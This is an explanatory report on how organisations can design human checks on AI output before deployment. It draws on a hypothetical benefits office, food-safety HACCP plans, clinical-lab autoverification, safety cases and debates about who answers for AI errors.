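# Designing human checks on AI output before deployment: owners, standards of comparison and error response

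## What stands between an AI system's output and its use

Organisations send customers letters drafted by AI systems, run code the systems write, and rely on their summaries and reports. An organisation's *verification layer* is the people, tools and rules it uses to check this output before it is used. The layer may include several specialists and many automatic tests, or only one employee with an approve button. An organisation that passes AI output straight to its customers has no such layer. A verification layer has four parts: an owner, a reference, a checker and an error response.

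The *owner* is the named person who must answer for an output or class of outputs and has the power to stop or change it. Someone who takes the blame for a bad output but cannot hold it back is not an owner. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such arrangements create an illusion of human control, because people are responsible but lack the means to prevent harm.

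The *reference* is whatever the checker compares an output with to decide whether it is right. It can be a record, a rule, a specification, a measured result or an expert's judgment, but it cannot be the output itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a bibliography entry. An invented entry can have authors, a title, a journal and a year, just as a real one does, so someone who reads only the citing paper cannot tell them apart. The checker has to search the literature to find out whether the cited work exists. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. They also describe a report by the consultancy Deloitte that the Australian government published with a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher exposed the quotation by going to the press.

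The *checker* is the person or tool that compares the output with the reference. The owner can also be the checker, though in a large organisation they are often different. Without a reference, a checker can judge only whether the output looks right.

The *error response* is the steps that follow an error: stop, contain the damage, correct what has already gone out, notify the people affected, find the cause and change the rules. It has to cover both the errors that a checker catches and *escaped errors*, which pass the check and end up in use. Caught and escaped errors often occur together, since a mistake that a checker finds in today's output may also be in last week's.

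In an invented example, a benefits office has bought an AI system that reads each claimant's file and drafts a decision letter. The letter tells the claimant whether the office will pay, how much, from what date and how to appeal. The system drafts 1,000 letters a week, and 3% of them contain one error that changes what the claimant receives or does. The error might be a wrong amount, a refusal on a ground that does not apply, or an appeal deadline that is wrong by a month. That makes 30 faulty letters a week, or about 1,500 a year. The office does not know the error rate or which letters are faulty, and it has not yet given anyone any responsibility for the system or its letters.

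### Verification, validation, review and oversight

People use these four words loosely, and much confusion about checking AI output comes from treating them as the same activity.

*Verification* means checking whether an output matches its reference. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, verify a product by proving that it conforms to its requirements. *Validation* means checking whether those were the right requirements. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, which appear in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" In the benefits office, a letter passes verification if the amount, the reasons and the dates agree with the claimant's file and the benefit rules. All 1,000 letters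 could pass and still leave claimants unable to work out what to do next. The office would then have asked for the wrong kind of letter, and comparing the letters with the files wouldn't reveal the mistake. NASA advises its engineers to validate often in the earliest phases of a project, while changing direction is still cheap.

*Review* means that someone read the output, whether or not they compared it with a reference. A caseworker who reads a letter without opening the claimant's file has reviewed it but verified almost nothing in it. Review can still be worth the time. In software, a colleague traditionally reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of this practice besides finding defects, including passing on knowledge and keeping the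 team aware of what is changing. An organisation that wants those benefits has a reason to keep people reading, but it should not count the reading as verification.

*Oversight* is the broadest of the four. Gaube and colleagues define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when they judge that a risk requires it. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to read brain scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is overseeing it, as are a developer who tracks its accuracy over months and retrains it when performance drops, and a compliance officer who demands the retraining. Verifying single outputs is therefore one part of oversight, and an organisation can do it well while nobody monitors the system as a whole. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube and colleagues observe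 that what such oversight should entail is "typically unspecified".

### Why the layer has become a design question

For most of the history of office work and programming, people had little need to design checks on output. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes the success of code review to a "happy accident of relative speed". Senior programmers could read a change faster than junior programmers could write it, so review kept pace without planning. Supervisors could likewise read letters faster than typists could type them. AI systems now produce long pieces of work faster than a person can read them.

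Software companies have the best records of what happened next. In April 2026, Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reported that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. That figure includes all approved code, whether an engineer studied it for an hour or glanced at it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of lines in a change submitted by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Each developer was therefore submitting roughly three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

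*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how review changed at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output with AI, and by April 2026 they roughly had. By then the number of proposed changes had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became less thorough, as the share of changes on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

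He and colleagues found that the company did not reverse AI-assisted changes more often than before, nor did it need more fixes afterwards, so the evidence does not show that standards collapsed. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing humans, or the silent approvals may never have caught much. These measures are also coarse and miss any error that nobody has noticed yet. The case does establish that how the company checked changes was almost completely different within a year, and that the number its managers were watching, changes merged per engineer, did not reflect this.

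Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of review and 22% found it easier. Developers who used AI to help them review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not, although most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Reviewers also met more colleagues who could not explain the changes they had submitted. One interviewee was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers used to be able to ask the author what a piece of work was for, but some teams are losing this informal reference for judging the work.

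People also comment less on code changes in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on changes without detectable AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Because both rates fell, AI authorship alone cannot explain the decline, which fits better with reviewers having more code of every kind to read.

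Most office work, such as writing benefits letters, has no records comparable to those for coding. But Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, thinks coding is only about a year ahead of other industries. In *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), he describes an organisation with "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable". He expects ordinary businesses to borrow techniques that engineers developed for safety-critical technology.

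Besides the problem of speed, readers have lost a clue they often relied on without knowing it. Writing well took effort, so a well-made text was some evidence of a careful author. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) argues in economic terms that a text is informative about its producer when it is harder to produce for someone who lacks the quality in question, and that AI shrinks this difference in difficulty. Academic reviewers relied heavily on the clue. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished manuscript used to serve as proof of months of work, but that length and good prose no longer separate good papers from bad.

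*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million scientific preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among recent papers written without AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The detection of AI use was imperfect and publication is a rough measure of quality, but the pattern held when the researchers used referees' scores from a machine-learning conference instead. The models used for those papers also wrote far less well than today's.

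Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found something similar on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire programmers for single jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, a noticeably better-tailored application raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring was worth paying for because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After the tools spread, tailoring stopped predicting success, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

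Neither study concerns people checking AI drafts for factual errors, so applying their findings to the benefits office is an inference, though a short one. A human clerk who misread a file might also have left a muddled sentence or a blank field, and a supervisor skimming the pile could notice it and look more closely. The AI system writes its 30 faulty letters in the same clear, courteous prose as the other 970, so skimming for signs of carelessness will not find them.

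### "A human will review it"

Suppose the office manager writes only one line about checking in the project plan: a human will review every letter. The manager has not specified who will do this or what power that person will have. The caseworker who reads the letters may have no authority to hold one back, and the manager who has the authority may never see them, so the letters have no owner. The caseworker also does not know whether to compare each draft with the claimant's file, the benefit rules, both, or only her sense of how such letters usually sound. Nor does she know whether a program checks the amounts before she does, or how many letters she has to review each day. If she finds a wrong appeal deadline, she can correct that letter, but nobody has told her whether to stop the rest of the batch or who should look for the same mistake in letters already sent.

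The manager's situation would be common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 14% of whom worked in organisations with clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey and has an interest in a low number. Even so, software teams have practised formal review for decades, and a benefits office would probably start with less experience of it.

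Filling in the missing parts takes a series of decisions, and Li and colleagues propose an order for them. They suggest that a designer first establish what reference a judgment needs, then decide who checks and how often, and then specify who has the authority to set or revise the goal. Their order does not cover when an organisation can make each decision with any confidence. For the benefits office, deployment is the day the first AI-drafted letter reaches a claimant. The office could name an owner before that day, but it needs experience to know how many of the 30 faulty letters its caseworkers will catch. Many of the other decisions are harder to place, such as how many letters one person should check in a day or which errors should halt the whole batch. The office can decide these in advance, but its answers may turn out to be wrong.

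## What it means to design checks before deployment

Before the benefits office sends its first AI-drafted letter, it can decide the structure of its checks, their settings, and a procedure for changing both. The *structure* covers who owns the letters, who may stop them, and at what points someone checks them. The *settings* are the numbers and limits that people and programs apply at those points, such as how many letters a caseworker checks each day, or how large a payment can be before a second person must look at it. The *procedure for change* covers who may alter the rules, what evidence they need, and how they test a new version before the office relies on it.

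Before deployment, the office can decide who will judge whether a particular letter is right and which documents they must read, but not what they will conclude. Suppose a claimant's adult son moved out in March but still receives his post at her address. When her file arrives, someone has to judge whether she now lives alone and so qualifies for a higher payment.

Settings are partly predictions, so the office will need a procedure for changing the ones that turn out wrong. Food producers and clinical laboratories have designed checks this way for decades, and several laboratories have published how their initial settings worked out.

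### Food safety: limits and responses written before production

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) is a system for making food safe by controlling how producers make it. NACMCF, a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food, sets out seven principles in *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) and applies them to a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties.

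1. Analyse the hazards. A team lists what could contaminate the food at each step and picks out the hazards that are reasonably likely to cause illness or injury if nobody controls them. For the patties, these include *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli* in the raw meat.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps at which the plant can apply control and must do so to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because heat kills the bacteria.
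3. Set critical limits, which separate safe operation from unsafe. The team in the example concludes that the patties need the equivalent of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. It turns this into limits on the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt that carries the patties through, and their thickness and composition.
4. Decide how to monitor the limits: who measures what, and how often. Continuous measurement is best where the plant can manage it.
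5. Write the corrective actions. For each critical control point, the plan covers what staff do when the process misses a limit, who is responsible, and what they record. They have to correct the cause and decide what becomes of the undercooked patties.
6. Verify that the system works. Before and during its introduction, experts from outside the team check that the chosen heat kills the bacteria and that the oven delivers it to every patty. Afterwards, staff review the monitoring (once a shift, for example) and the records every month, and outside experts review the whole system every year.
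7. Keep records, including the reasoning behind the hazard analysis, the oven readings and every corrective action.

The plant writes its limits and corrective actions before production starts. If the oven runs too cool to meet a limit, the shift supervisor does not have to debate whether the patties are probably safe. The missed limit is a *trigger*, a condition set in advance that starts an error response.

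A plant that follows these principles does little testing of the finished food. Tests for bacteria take too long, and a plant would need an impractical number of samples to detect rare contamination reliably. If one patty in 1,000 carried the bacteria, testing 60 patties would give only about a 6% chance of finding any. NACMCF warns that inadequate sampling can give people a false sense of security.

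The current version of the US regulation *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (eCFR, 1996) requires meat and poultry plants to have a HACCP plan if their analysis finds a likely hazard. A responsible official must sign the plan when the plant adopts it, whenever the plant changes it, and at least once a year. The plant must also reassess the plan after any change that could affect the hazards, such as a new supplier of raw materials, a higher production volume or different personnel.

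The same regulation sets a default response to unforeseen problems. The plant must hold the affected product, review whether it is acceptable, keep anything harmful off the market, and have a trained person decide whether to add the new hazard to the plan. The people who write a HACCP plan therefore don't have to predict every failure, as long as they make sure that the plant holds the product when an unexpected one occurs and refers the problem to someone who can change the plan.

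The international standard, Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969, last revised in 2022), adds two requirements that would matter to the benefits office. The person who verifies the system should not be the one who monitors and takes corrective actions. If the producer finds a significant hazard that it cannot control at any step, it should change the product or the process.

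### Clinical laboratories: releasing results by rule

Laboratory specialists traditionally read every blood test result before a doctor could see it. With *autoverification*, a program applies a set of rules to each result, releases those that pass them all, and sends the rest to a specialist. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, describe how a Beijing hospital built and tested such a system with 1,391,701 results. The program first looks for signs that the measurement failed, such as a clotted sample or an analyser that has not passed quality control. It then applies three kinds of rule to the result.

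A *limit check* compares the result with a fixed range. For TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, the hospital chose 0.151 to 8.456 units, the range that contained 99% of its past results.

A *delta check* compares the result with the same patient's previous one, if the patient had a test in the past 60 days. Some change is normal, so the hospital calculated how large a change would be surprising:

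RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVA² + CVI²)

RCV is the reference change value, the largest percentage change the program accepts. CVA is the analyser's own variation, and CVI is the natural variation within one person. Z is 1.96, which sets the threshold at 95% confidence, and the formula includes √2 because both the old and new results vary. For TSH, CVA is 7.1% and CVI is 21.2%, which gives an RCV of 62%. The program therefore accepts a rise in TSH from 2.0 to 3.0, which is 50%, but holds the result for a specialist if TSH rises from 2.0 to 3.5, which is 75%.

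*Logic rules* compare different results from the same sample. The pituitary normally produces less TSH when thyroid hormones are plentiful, so if TSH and thyroid hormones are both high, either something has disturbed the measurement or the patient has a rare condition. The hospital wrote ten such rules with its hormone specialists. In a one-week trial, the rules flagged 75 of 5,668 samples.

Each kind of rule compares a result with a different reference: other patients' results, the patient's own past results, or the other hormones in the sample. No rule compares it with the patient's true hormone level, because the laboratory has no separate way of knowing that level. The rules therefore catch implausible results, but a wrong result that looks ordinary can still pass.

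Gao and colleagues first tested the program on 503 simulated cases, and it stopped all 307 that it should have stopped. They then ran a five-day trial on real samples, in which senior technologists reread 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed and found no errors. This is limited evidence, because even if 2% of the passed results had been wrong, a sample of 151 would have had about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

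During the first three months of routine use, 75.2% of samples passed. Staff reviewed the rest and found that some limits were too tight. The limit check for the hormone T3 accepted 0.70 to 1.65 units, but the laboratory's normal range was 0.66 to 1.92, so the program was holding back normal results. After the hospital loosened the limits, the pass rate rose to 77.8% and the median turnaround time fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6. The higher pass rate does not show that the program got better at finding errors, because looser limits always let more results through.

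A Turkish hospital laboratory made the opposite mistake: its limits were too wide. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that the laboratory first set its limits for electrolytes, such as sodium and potassium, by adding a margin for measurement error to the normal range. Small disturbances in the electricity or water supply shifted some results, but not enough to break the limits or fail the delta check, so the program kept approving them. Specialists noticed because they continued to review results by hand for about six months, with the program's verdict displayed next to each one. The laboratory then removed the margin.

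Limits that are too tight are easier to notice than ones that are too loose. Tight limits create extra work, and the people doing it soon see that much of it is pointless. Someone has to look at results the program has passed to discover a loose limit, and once a laboratory relies on the program, it has little reason to do so. Çinpolat could not calculate how often the Turkish program wrongly accepted a result, because the laboratory had not compared human and automatic decisions on every sample.

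Another Chinese hospital did make that comparison. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, ran their blood-clotting rules for a month without letting the program release any results, while two experienced staff checked all the samples as before. The program passed 10,828 of 13,949 samples, and the reviewers would have stopped five of these. A tiny clot had probably affected the measurements in all five. Each result was within its limits, but the combination was suspicious. The hospital changed its logic rules, ran the comparison for another month, found no wrongly passed samples among 14,295, and only then let the program release results. The program also held many samples unnecessarily, as 2,263 of the 3,121 it held in the first month were fine.

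All three laboratories began with expert advice and a published guideline but still had to change their rules. Responsibilities and safeguards are easier to settle before deployment, as Croatia's guidance for laboratories illustrates. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, list nine ways of choosing a limit and leave the choice to each laboratory because patients differ from place to place. They are much firmer about who does what. The laboratory manager appoints a team and approves both its rules and its test report before the program goes into use. Where the program releases results immediately, staff must be able to stop it at any moment.

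Rimac and colleagues also want the team to set the criteria for passing a test before running it. The team then tries simulated results just above, exactly at and just below every limit, and compares the program's decisions with those of specialists. It checks the system again after any change to the rules or the analysers, and at least once a year even without changes. Regulators of medical AI can also approve a maker's planned changes when they approve the original product.

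### The safety case

An organisation may also have to convince someone, such as a regulator or its own board, that its whole arrangement is good enough. Safety engineers do this with a *safety case*, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Other industries have since adopted them, and some developers of the most advanced AI systems now include them in their safety policies.

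A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The benefits office might claim that it can safely use the AI system for routine renewals. It would argue that a separate program recalculates every amount and that a caseworker compares every refusal with the claimant's file. Its evidence would be the results of a trial. Writing this down would show the office that it doesn't know how many wrong refusals its caseworkers catch. It would have to find out or make a narrower claim, for instance that the system is safe enough for letters that award the full amount.

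People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of a safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The forms of evidence in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) include tests of the system's behaviour, comparisons with how people or other systems perform, explanations of how the model works, and structured expert judgment for questions that tests have not fully answered.

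Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of safety cases for advanced AI. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Safety cases for advanced AI tend to come after development and to rest on testers having found nothing wrong with the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions at every stage, not merely because they don't crash in tests. A case written at the end to justify a decision already taken can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", which is one form of the wider worry that rules written in advance will not hold up in use.

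The benefits office is buying a finished system, so it has no influence over how the developers trained it. But it can start its safety case early, while deciding which letters the system will draft and what information the system will receive.

### A framework for describing oversight

A safety case for the letters would have to describe who watches the system and what they can do if something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues' framework for this separates the work from its supervision. The *task layer* contains the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation's rules for the work. In the benefits office these would be the drafting of letters, the drafting system, the caseworkers, and the benefit rules and deadlines. The *oversight layer* contains the job of supervising the task layer, the people who do it, their tools, and their own rules and reporting lines. One person can have a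 role in both layers, as a caseworker does when she uses a draft and reports a pattern of errors.

Within the fixed arrangement of layers, overseers repeat a loop of four steps. They *monitor* the work, *assess* the risk, *decide* whether to act and, if necessary, *intervene*. Each step can fail. An overseer may not receive the relevant information, may miss or misread it, or may lack the authority, skill or time to act. Organisations can decide on some interventions beforehand and leave others to the overseer's professional judgment.

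Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight, and groups of co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, where an AI system scores recorded job interviews, completing the template showed that two overseers shared responsibility in a way that could let each leave a problem to the other. The air traffic control example includes a procedure for changing the system. Before using an altered system, organisations often run it in simulation for several weeks without an incident.

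These exercises were done on paper, so they suggest that the template helps people think through a design but do not establish whether the resulting oversight catches errors. They also show that an organisation can complete the template without choosing its settings. In the hiring example, a tool warns managers when the system has transcribed an interview badly, a particular risk for applicants whose first language is not English. The example leaves managers to decide how bad a transcription must be before they ignore the score. The benefits office could likewise fill in every box and still not know how many wrong deadlines should stop a batch.

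### Where letters differ from laboratory results

A thyroid result is one number on a known scale. The Beijing hospital could work out what was normal from more than a million earlier results, and many patients came back for another test within two months. Parts of a benefits letter are similar. A program could check that the amount does not exceed the legal maximum (a limit check), compare it with the claimant's previous award (a delta check), and confirm that the appeal deadline is the right number of days after the date of the letter (a logic rule).

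A decision letter contains both a number and an interpretation, which is the reason for a refusal. The reason has no scale, and a hundred correct refusals may have little in common, so there is no normal range to calculate. A program can confirm that the law allows the reason, but whether it applies to this claimant depends on facts scattered through her file. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for laboratories. They treat interpreting a result as a separate task from autoverification because it depends on the patient's circumstances, including medication that their laboratory's system does not record in a usable form.

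Letters also contain many facts, which makes automatic release harder even when each fact is easy to check. In the Turkish laboratory, 71% of individual results passed the rules, but only 21% of tubes passed on every test. Çinpolat notes that a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. This is because a normal range is usually defined to cover 95% of healthy people (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). An office that wrote 20 rules of this kind for each letter could hold back most of its correct letters.

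HACCP also depends on knowledge that the office lacks. Scientists know how much heat kills the bacteria, so the plant can rely on its oven readings and largely avoid testing the patties. Nobody knows of a comparable setting that makes an AI system's letters correct, so the office has to inspect the finished letters, which is the method that food producers adopted HACCP to avoid. The office can reduce the problem by following the Codex Alimentarius rule for hazards that a producer cannot control, which is to change the process. For instance, if its existing payment software calculates amounts reliably, the office could insert those figures into the letters instead of having the AI system write them.

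Other kinds of AI output resemble laboratory results to varying degrees. Programmers can run code and count the tests it fails, but code can pass every test and still go wrong in a situation nobody thought to test. Advice is harder to check than code or letters, because the outcome may take months to appear and good advice can still turn out badly.

The office can copy much of what food plants and laboratories do without using numbers. It can name the people responsible, write down what they will do about each foreseeable kind of error, and hold any letter with an unforeseen problem until someone has examined it. It can have one person check the letters and another verify that those checks work. Codex Alimentarius accepts anything staff can observe as a critical limit, such as whether a package carries the correct allergen label, so the office could require every refusal to identify the document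 in the file that supports it.

The office can also copy Wang and colleagues' trial. For some weeks the AI system would draft letters while caseworkers kept writing their own, and only the caseworkers' letters would go out. The comparison would take longer than in a laboratory, because someone would have to read both letters and the file, and caseworkers might disagree about which letter was right. Specialists disagree about numbers too. Çinpolat cites a study in which seven reviewers' decisions on blood results showed only minimal to moderate agreement with a laboratory's automatic rules.

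How long the trial should last depends on which errors the office wants to find. With 30 faulty letters in every 1,000, a week or two would reveal the common errors. An error as rare as the missed clots, which affected five samples in nearly 14,000, might not appear in two months.

The office would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever the system changed. It might not know about a change, as a laboratory does when it buys a new analyser or a meat plant does when it changes its supplier. The company that provides the drafting system could replace the underlying model without telling the office, and the letters might look the same as before. A promise to recheck after every change is of little use unless the contract requires the company to announce changes early enough for the office to test them.

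## Who answers for an output

The benefits office can name the people responsible for its letters before it sends the first one. But "responsible" has several meanings, and an office that confuses them may name the wrong person. Suppose the AI system drafts a refusal letter with a two-month appeal deadline when the law allows only one month. A caseworker approves the letter, the claimant appeals in the sixth week, and the tribunal rejects her appeal as late.

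The drafting system *caused* the error, perhaps because someone at the supplier had changed its instructions. The caseworker had the *task of preventing* it, because her job was to compare the letter with the rules. Somebody now has to *answer for* it, which means explaining to the claimant what went wrong, justifying how the office checks its letters, and putting the matter right. The office may be *legally liable*, since a claimant seeking compensation would normally pursue the public body and not the caseworker. EU law also places its duties on the organisation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that when an organisation uses an AI system, employees who follow the organisation's instructions are not separate deployers.

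In a one-person business, the same person usually has the task, answers for the result and bears the liability. In a larger organisation these roles separate, and managers may assume that whoever was closest to an error should answer for it. An office can be fully liable for the letters it sends even when nobody in it has the power to stop them, though managers may assume that this liability means somebody is in charge of them.

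### What an owner needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. The conditions are meant for overseers in general, but they also work as a test of whether a proposed owner can do the job.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A caseworker who can mark a letter as wrong has only a pseudo-option if the letter goes out overnight anyway.
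- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to act well. She needs the claimant's file, the benefit rules, some idea of what the system tends to get wrong, and the knowledge of how to hold a letter. She does not need to know everything.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted lacks it, and so does someone whose work is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
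- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A hiring manager who has to prevent unfair rejections but also has to invite only the best-scoring candidates may not want to look too hard for unfairness.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an organisation cannot make someone morally responsible for an error just by naming them in a plan. A caseworker who has 90 seconds per letter and no access to the files is not to blame for missing a wrong deadline, even if checking deadlines is part of her job. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may not match theirs, so a court might disagree.

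In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding is about how participants perceived their role, so it does not show that giving overseers a choice prevents crashes.

An office can also accidentally discourage an owner from overriding drafts. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must justify their decisions will often pay closer attention. But if a caseworker must file a report every time she overrides a draft, she may let a doubtful one stand because she cannot yet prove it wrong. An office that wants reports could also ask for one when she approves a draft refusal, so that approving is not always the easier choice.

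Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not try to say how much of each a given setting requires. Intentions are particularly hard to inspect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

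### When nobody seems responsible, or the wrong person does

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can meet these conditions for a machine that learns. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning system's behaviour depends on what it learned in training and use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that we cannot fairly hold them responsible for what such a system does, and that our usual ways of assigning responsibility leave a gap.

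The main reply is that people choose to use an unpredictable system, and they can answer for that choice. The benefits office can learn from a trial that about 30 of next week's 1,000 letters will be faulty, though it cannot predict which ones. It can then decide whether to send letters at that error rate and how to check them first. Whoever makes that decision has power over the risk and knows enough about it to answer for it, even without knowing anything about a particular letter.

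This reply works best for errors the office could have discovered. An entirely new kind of error might reach a claimant without anyone having been careless, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Someone can still have the job of explaining and correcting the error. The office can therefore name an owner before settling the philosophical dispute, because requiring her to answer for letters doesn't imply that every error will be her fault.

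In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, an operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when they take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

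A death in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of her idea. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone, where she was streaming a television programme.

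Vasquez could steer and brake, and she could have seen the road if she had looked up. Her self-control is harder to judge. Watching a car drive itself along a familiar route is the kind of dull work that Sterz and colleagues describe, and Uber had made it harder the previous autumn by removing the second employee from each car. Managers could have reviewed recordings from a driver-facing camera but rarely did.

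The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with their tendency to become complacent. However, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

This looks like a moral crumple zone, but it also supports the usual reply to Elish, that the person nearest the accident sometimes had control and failed to use it. The two positions are compatible if each person answers for what they could have changed. Vasquez chose to watch a programme and could have put the phone away. Only Uber's managers could have restored the second employee, checked the recordings or delayed the tests until the software was better. A caseworker who approves letters without opening the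 files is in a similar position to Vasquez if she has time to open them. If the office has given her too many letters, its managers should answer for the errors she misses.

### Engineers, lawyers and bankers

Several professions already attach a person's name to work that others helped produce. They differ in how close the person has to be to the work.

In the United States, a licensed engineer certifies plans with a personal seal. The engineer must have been in *responsible charge* of the work, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines as active involvement from conception to completion. This means making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them, and reading finished drawings is not enough. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI tools to draft a report on a pollutant and plans for groundwater equipment.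 He reviewed the report thoroughly but only glanced over the plans, in which his client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board found that he had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself.

An engineer who seals plans must know enough to have made the decisions in them, and can lose the licence to practise. By this standard, a caseworker who reads finished letters would not be in charge of them, even if she read every word. To be in charge, she would have to decide the claim herself and use the AI system only to write up her decision. That would be much safer, but it would save far less of her time.

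Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims are supported by evidence or likely to be. The lawyer need not have written the filing, but must know that the cases it cites exist and support the argument. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting filing without reading the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts can also refer a lawyer for professional discipline, which may end the lawyer's career.

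These penalties have not stopped the problem. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases worldwide that involved material invented by AI. Some of the people responsible had no lawyer, and courts did not always impose a penalty. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, so the count can't be used to work out how often lawyers sign such filings without checking them properly. The cases do show that a person can have a clear duty, a simple way to check and a great deal to lose, and still not check. In court, an opposing lawyer at least has a reason to look up every citation, whereas a benefits claimant may have nobody who can tell her that her letter is wrong.

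At British banks, the people who answer for work are much further removed from individual pieces of it. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, regulators approve the people who fill a bank's most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Senior managers therefore do not have to inspect every transaction, but they do have to know how their area works, where it is likely to fail and whether its controls are adequate. Those who fall short can lose money or be banned from the industry.

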